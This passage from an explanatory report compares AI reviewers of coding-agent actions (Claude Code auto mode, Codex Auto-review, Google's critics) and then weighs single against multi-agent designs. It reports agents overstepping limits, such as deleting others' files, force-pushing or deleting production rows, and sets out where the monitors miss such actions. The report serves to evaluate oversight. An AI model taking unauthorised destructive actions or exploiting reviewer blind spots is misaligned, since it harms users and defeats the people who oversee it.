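If the harness in the branch incident had asked for permission first, the programmer would have seen the exact delete command and could have refused it. But asking a person works only if they read the command before approving it.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent that asks before each command may interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of these prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

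Most commands are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users' other choices are better evidence of whether they read. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do read some of what it asks them to approve. But many also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered every command that starts Python, which allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written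 the same kind of Python rule.

In practice, then, a reviewing model often replaces a hurried click or no check at all.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. A tool call goes through these stages until one of them settles it:

1. Read-only tools run at once, as do commands that the user has narrowly allowed. The harness suspends broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command, for as long as auto mode is on.
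2. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because a programmer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to an approval reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. The reviewer first answers with a single token, block or allow, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
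4. If it answers "block", the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still objects, the harness blocks the action and the controller has to find another. The limit of 3 denials in a row or 20 in total then applies.

The second reading costs little, because only the final instruction differs and nearly all the rest of the input is already cached.

The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing other people's review. The reviewer has to judge an action by its effect, not its wording, so if the controller writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does. It also has to treat anything the controller chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches"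 doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the controller's tool calls, so it never sees the controller's justifications for an action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the reviewer because they can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to take over the agent. The controller still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning to any that look suspicious.

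Removing this material can hide where the controller got a detail. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the controller cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the controller found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation, partly because including the prose and tool results made the reviewer do worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, meaning well-intentioned actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts: the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine.

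The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### How Codex Auto-review works

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, depends more on a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer enforces whatever the model writes. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside chosen folders and run local commands, but can't reach the network. To do more, it has to request an exception, which Auto-review sends to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

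Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings, so other deployments may differ from this snapshot.

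According to Trębacz and colleagues, one reason to use a separate agent as the reviewer is that OpenAI optimises the controller to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the controller's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It doesn't see the controller's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. So OpenAI's reviewer has evidence that Anthropic's lacks, but it also reads text that an attacker could have written.

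The two products also differ in which actions they review. A shell command that deletes a file in the project folder goes to Claude Code's reviewer, but in Codex it usually runs without review because the sandbox allows it. Codex ends the current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

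### What the companies measured

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage, which gives a quick answer, would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage reduced this false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

Anthropic measured the miss rate on only 52 real overeager actions, and the reviewer let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

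In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history that colleagues share. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

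Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more wrong objections than right ones, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the reviewer would stop about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable mainly because a false alarm usually leads to only a single retry.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. The two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were partly invented, so this result doesn't show that its reviewer is more accurate than Anthropic's. In a March 2026 sample of real requests, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of those that users had approved. This measure treats the users' approvals as correct, although the reviewer exists because of approval fatigue. In adversarial tests, people and automated attackers misled both companies' reviewers in some cases.

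### Testers compared with auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

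Anthropic reports 800 commands that only auto mode stopped and 6 that only the tester stopped. The other two figures in this table follow from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have helped little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They also grew less careful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

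The result probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and knew less about what a normal command there looked like. Each tester saw only one planted command. That is enough to compare averages across the group, but it can't show how someone behaves after discovering a dangerous prompt, and that discovery might make anyone read the next prompt more closely.

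The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the user hadn't asked for them, so a reviewer with a list of dangerous actions should do well on them. Anthropic's own 52 cases suggest that the reviewer does worse when the user has said something that sounds like permission. The study also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it compares only one of the two kinds of error.

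Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison uses real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. A programmer may keep manual approval because the work involves a production database, and those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, auto mode's share would look lower for that reason alone.

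### A stress test with vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on the kind of request that caused the branch incident. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named one target and others covered a range. The environment always contained similar items that the controller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was supposed to leave alone.

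The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the reviewer never checked. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and the controller often edited those records directly. Auto mode allows such edits without review, and they made up 36.8% of all actions and 51 of the 115 misses. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

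Most of the remaining difference between the two miss rates comes from how the cases were chosen. Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that someone thought went too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they stress that the two rates aren't comparable. Their result is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it shows that the reviewer is unreliable when a request doesn't make clear what is allowed.

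Higher stakes made the reviewer stricter but not much better at telling which actions to stop. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-impact environments, such as a development server, to 74.7% in high-impact ones, such as a live server, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Over the whole test, auto mode increased the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

### Rules that the reviewer never received

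The reviewer may have judged badly, or it may have lacked the information to judge well. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on later versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, so its verdicts depended only slightly on whether an action was in scope.

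Yang and colleagues then checked which rule each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. In 132 cases, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range but did not say whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The controller proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

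Next, they added a sentence to each request saying what the controller was allowed to do, for example that it could delete only the user's own files in the development area. They showed the reviewers the same recorded actions again, with and without that sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
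| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from those in the first run because the verdicts vary between runs. Given the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stronger reviewing models didn't help. With a stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the harness counts as a block. In another test, that model raised false alarms on 134 of 224 permitted actions, compared with 23 for the weaker one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted, presumably in cases where the conversation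 contained the answer.

Tool outputs helped only when the reviewer was given the rules. Across nine models in a common test, adding outputs changed the miss rate from 58% to 62% when the rules weren't stated, and from 9% to 2% when they were. Job cancellations show the reason most clearly, because the command may contain only a job number, and the owner's name appears only in the output of an earlier listing. With the rules stated, outputs lowered the miss rate on those cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic chose to withhold such outputs from its reviewer. Yang and colleagues didn't put malicious text in the outputs, so their test measures how withholding them affects the miss rate, but not how much it protects the reviewer from such text.

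A reviewer may approve an action even when it detects a lack of permission. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible.

Anthropic's instructions tell its reviewer to treat whatever the controller chose for itself as unauthorised, and by that standard it should have blocked many of these missed actions. Blocking them could also have prompted the controller to ask. Still, it would be unfair to attribute every miss to bad judgement, because a person who knew only the request could have read it the same way.

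Vague requests also cause problems outside these 128 tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of underspecified tasks, and the agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs.

Neither stress test had people review the same actions, and the 1,053 testers faced obvious dangers in someone else's project. None of these tests compared a reviewing model with users who see their own vague requests turned into exact commands. Those users have the information the model lacks, although they may not read closely enough to use it.

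### Google's two systems

In December 2025, Google announced a "user alignment critic" for Chrome's browsing agent. The critic is a second model, based on Gemini, that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. Google isolates it from untrusted web content for much the same reason that Anthropic removes tool results. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, and SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* lists user confirmations as a further safeguard.

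Google's semantic governance policies, available as a preview in November 2026, let a company add its own rules. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process:

1. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75.
2. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway outside the agent intercepts it.
3. A judging model reads the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the rules. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it obeys the rules.
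4. If the call passes both checks, it goes ahead. Otherwise a denial with a reason replaces it, so the agent never receives the call.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent used by a company's finance team. The company allows unreleased results to be sent only to its own addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller of accounts and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

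Written policies supply some of the rules that Yang and colleagues found missing. A company could state once that agents may delete only their own user's files, and the judge would apply this to every request. But the judge can apply a policy only if it has the facts the policy refers to, so Google advises putting the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions. Google also warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the judge only records them. It notes that the judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses.

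### Fixed limits or a model's judgement

The main objection to all these systems is that their verdicts vary. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is non-deterministic by nature. He prefers a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

A fixed limit on the agent's permissions gives a guarantee that a reviewing model, which can miss a harmful action, does not. If the agent's login for the shared server doesn't permit deleting branches, the branch incident can't happen however the controller interprets the request, so there is no miss rate to estimate.

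The companies concede that a reviewing model can't provide guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a compromise that gives up determinism for expressivity, and they don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic writes that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. But the companies argue that fixed limits are too blunt to use alone. A sandbox without network access stops an agent from leaking data, but also from downloading a library it needs. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs its own configuration, and both companies observed users responding to restrictions by switching them off, which also removes the guarantees those restrictions provided.

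Fixed rules also can't express everything a company cares about. Ordinary code can reliably enforce the $75 refund limit by comparing two numbers, without a language model, but there is no such test for a rule like "delete only what the user meant."

Each company combines fixed rules with a reviewing model. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, lists the sites it may and may not reach, and allows certain read-only commands outside the sandbox by rule. Auto-review handles the remaining actions, which were 7% of those in the snapshot. When too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox in small, specific ways rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. In August, Anthropic added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks. These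 aren't guarantees in Willison's sense, because a model still has to recognise that an action falls under them.

A program can also compute evidence for the model to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In one case, a user requested a database update, but the command for it also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The controller then made a backup and ran only the update. The typical review took about as long with the report as without it, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

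### Where a person's attention helps most

A user can prevent many bad actions more easily by stating limits at the start than by approving commands one at a time. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the scope stated, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. These are best-case figures, because the researchers took each scope statement from the answer key, and real users won't foresee every limit they care about. But the instruction "only my local branches" would have prevented the branch incident.

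Plans are another good place for human review. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with them, and one plan can cover many later commands. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

A reviewing model that removes most approval prompts could help users check the remaining ones more carefully. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user would have answered 3 prompts instead of 720. Fewer prompts may not be enough, though, since Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

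## When does dividing the task among several models beat one controller?

A single controller works from one growing history, even when approval reviewers, tests or second models check it. A developer can keep that history short by splitting the task among several model contexts. One recent study argues that a single controller should do at least as well as any such team. Another study used a fresh context for each of a million steps and finished without an error.

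### The argument that handoffs only lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single controller has in its context, and $M$ the messages that a divided system passes between its models. If the models write $M$ using only $C$, then

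$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore at least as low with $C$ as with $M$. A controller that has the full context could always write the same summary and answer from that, so having the original as well can't make its best possible answer worse.

This reasoning holds only if the controller uses its whole context perfectly, which real models don't do, and the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. If a subagent reads a file that the controller never opened, its report can add information, although a controller with the same tools could have read the file itself. Tran and Kiela also give the single controller and the team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers. They argue that many reported advantages of teams come from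 extra computation rather than the division of work.

The test questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The table averages accuracy over both sets and four models. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers answer them in order, and another model call combines the results. In the debate design, two models answer the question and criticise each other's answers.

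| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At higher limits, the single model did best on average, but debate did almost as well at 10,000. Models often used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential design as it did alone, but was less accurate.

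In that Gemini test, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential design got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, so it sometimes found an answer the single model had missed. But it also drifted from the question, and in 23 cases it found the right answer in its reasoning and then left it out of the final reply.

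Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see when the ranking would change. The single model was ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, but the sequential design was clearly better with 70% replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered both scores without changing the ranking. The tests used short, artificially damaged texts and no tools, so they don't show what happens to a controller after hundreds of tool calls.

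### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier work cited in the paper, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, after which their success rate fell to zero.

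The MAKER system starts a fresh context for every move. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and outputs the next move and the resulting position. The harness collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that reaches 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

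If each answer is right with probability $p$, and the harness requires a lead of $k$ votes at each of $n$ steps, the chance of a flawless run is

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-n}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for short replies. At that rate, a million-step run without voting has practically no chance of success. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

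Voting stays affordable when each agent makes few moves. If each agent made ten moves per reply, two replies would agree only if all ten moves matched. The expected cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. With one move per agent, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

The formula assumes that each answer fails independently, but voting can't fix a step that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Before the researchers discarded suspicious replies, more steps had two wrong votes than expected by chance. Discarding those replies removed some of these shared failures, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

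This puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and the next agent needs to know only the position of the discs. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study how reliably models carry out instructions. Few coding tasks have such a complete and compact description of their current state. Correct edits can also differ in wording, so a harness can't count votes just by matching identical answers.

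### The cost of a long context and the cost of a handoff

Anchan and Sen reconcile the two studies by comparing two sources of error. Their ledger measurements showed that a single controller becomes less accurate as its context grows. A divided system keeps each context short but can lose information at every handoff. Division is worthwhile when the errors it avoids outweigh those that handoffs add.

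Tran and Kiela conclude that if a model's accuracy didn't depend on the length of its context, every handoff would lose information and gain nothing. In the Hanoi puzzle, the handoff loses almost nothing because it includes the full position. It has to be nearly perfect, because over a million steps even a one-in-1,000 chance of losing something important at each handoff would ruin the run, however good the voting was.

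Anchan and Sen define the cost of a step as $-\ln(\text{probability of success})$, so adding the costs of several steps is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities of success. A small cost is close to the probability of failure, so a step with a cost of 0.02 fails about 2% of the time.

In their illustrative ledger, each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, and a handoff note takes 300. A single controller fails on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. Let $a = 0.002$ be the rise in cost with each transaction already in the context, $b = 0.0015$ the added cost of reading the note, and $h = 0.02$ the cost of the information lost in a handoff. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, division wins when the number of transactions $L$ satisfies

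$$L > \frac{2(h+b)}{a} = \frac{2(0.0215)}{0.002} = 21.5.$$

So the divided system wins from 22 transactions on. If the handoff cost rises to 0.05, the crossover moves to 52.

But changing agents after every transaction pays for too many handoffs. On a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{a}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.002}} \approx 4.5.$$

With these parameters, the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly is:

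| Transactions per agent | 20 transactions | 50 transactions | 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (single controller) | 57% | 6% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 56% | 22% | 5% |
| 5 | 71% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 35% | 12% |

The figure of 22 therefore overstates how long a task must be before division helps. With four transactions per agent, division helps from the eighth transaction under the same formulas. Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for these parameters rather than measuring them, so neither 22 nor 8 is a general rule.

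A single controller can divide a task in this sense by clearing its context between parts and continuing from a summary. Like using several models, this avoids a long history but has the drawbacks of a handoff. Compaction in Claude Code or Codex is also a handoff, even when the user sees one continuous conversation.

### The measured test

Anchan and Sen measured both effects for gpt-oss-20b, the small model from their earlier tests. To find how much a handoff hurt performance, they had the model process 12 transactions and then do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They used the results to predict how often a single controller would succeed, and how often a chain of agents that each handled five transactions would. Both systems then processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

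The predictions in the table again leave out percentage fees. The last column counts ledgers whose final balance was exactly right, including any fees.

| Transactions | Single: predicted, observed | Divided: predicted, observed | Final balance right: single, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

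The divided system outperformed the single controller at all three lengths, though it still failed on 90% of the longest ledgers. At 100 transactions, it read about 0.2 million input tokens per ledger, compared with 2 million for the single controller. On the shorter ledgers, the divided system generated more tokens in total because writing the notes took extra output.

The location of the crossover is less certain. The model predicted it at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledger tested had 20. The estimated handoff penalty was 0.036, and its interval included zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after finishing the runs, so their result is weaker evidence than a prediction fixed in advance.

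The test covers one model on one task, and the agents' notes suited that task well. Some transactions referred to others up to 12 steps earlier, and the instructions told each agent to list the last 12 transactions and every open hold. In most work, nobody knows beforehand which details a later agent will need. An agent summarising the billing repair, for example, might record the change to `orders.py` but not that the user had approved it only for due dates.

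### Which tasks benefit?

Kim and colleagues compared a wider range of tasks. They ran 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs. One design was a single agent, and the others were:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents exchange messages and debate.
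- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, which can also message one another.

The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
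| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all team designs and benchmarks, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, but the effect was large on some tasks.

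In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third considered the effects on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the lead agent combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three turns. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. In Anchan and Sen's terms, the team added handoffs to a task too short for a single agent's context to become a problem.

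Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On WorkBench, however, the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks. The 45% threshold comes from tests of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models will exceed it on more of these benchmarks, but users may give them harder work.

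The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose lead agent acts as a critic of the others' work. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused in the execution traces, not ratios of failed tasks. Average failure rates were 53% for single agents, 63% for independent teams and 54% for centralised ones. The statistical analysis also found no significant overall effect of error amplification on success after accounting for the other measures.

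A lead agent's checks also take time. Centralised teams needed almost four times as many turns as single agents, and hybrid teams needed about six times as many.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict success from the model, the task and the team's behaviour. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. It was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so individual comparisons on them are imprecise.

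How much a task benefits from being divided can depend on how it is divided. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that includes calculations for several investors whose transactions are buried in long price tables. Systems that automatically divided the work gained at most 6.6 points. An expert gave each investor's records to separate agents and used ordinary code to coordinate them, which raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more than sampling several answers and taking the most common. The weaker GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it couldn't do the individual parts reliably.

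### A controller that critiques drafts and picks the next model

A system can also divide work by passing the same problem between models of different strengths. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small controller trained to do this for mathematics problems. The controller chooses a model to write a first draft, then judges the draft and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it writes a critique and picks a model to make the next attempt, giving that model the problem, the latest draft and the critique. The controller reads only the latest draft, so its context doesn't grow with each round.

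During training, the controller earned half its reward for judging the draft correctly and half for choosing a model that solved the problem. A penalty discouraged overuse of the strongest model. Without the penalty, the controller sent every problem to that model.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two controllers, each with a pool of three models. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the strongest model in both pools and could handle at most a quarter of the calls.

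| Method | 7B controller | 4B controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller answers alone | 52.9% | 62.3% |
| Random choice of model | 56.1% | 50.1% |
| Router-R1 (an earlier trained router) | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Critique and routing | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| Strongest model answers alone | 85.9% | 85.9% |

A controller that solved only 53% of problems by itself could direct other models to solve 80.5%. Allowing a second attempt produced most of the gain from repeated attempts. But neither system beat the strongest model working alone, so the benefit was using that model less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that extra rounds add computation and delay. A limit on calls also doesn't show how much money the system saves. The training depended on problems with known answers, which makes it harder to apply to tasks such as designing a research project.

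### Subagents in current products

Coding products usually keep one lead model and let it delegate parts of the work. Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported in coding agents by March 2026. Their main purpose is to keep the lead model's context short. *Subagents*, in OpenAI's Codex documentation, warns that exploration notes, test logs and command output can bury useful information in the main conversation. It recommends keeping requirements, decisions and final outputs with the main agent while subagents explore or run tests.

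Claude Code includes several kinds of subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Explore searches the code and can't edit files, Plan gathers information for a plan, and a general-purpose subagent can investigate and make changes. The lead model uses each subagent's description to decide when to delegate. Developers can add their own subagents, restrict their tools, or run them on a cheaper model.

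Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large project. Side tasks might include finding a shared date-formatting function or tracing how an existing service handles logins.

In the billing repair, a subagent could have listed every part of the shop that used the order date. That list would have included the sales report, and the lead model could have asked the user about it before editing `orders.py`. The search needs little background and returns a short result, so the handoff should lose little information.

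Dividing the edits would be riskier. If one subagent changed the order date to Tokyo time while another separately corrected the due date in `billing.py`, the code might correct for the time zone twice. OpenAI advises more caution when several agents write code in parallel than when they only read it. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate copy of the project, which keeps unfinished edits apart but doesn't ensure that the finished edits work together.

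Products also differ in who decides to divide the work. According to its May 2026 documentation, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI said Codex waited for all the requested results before giving one combined response. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's post from July, describes an optional feature that lets the model start subagents when it judges that parallel work would help. By default, at most three subagents can be active at once.

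Even a read-only subagent may lack information that the lead model has. To save time and money, Anthropic doesn't load a project's CLAUDE.md file for the Explore and Plan subagents. If that file required all dates to use Tokyo time, an Explore subagent could report that a UTC date in `orders.py` looked correct. The lead model would have to catch the mistake or include the rule when delegating the search.
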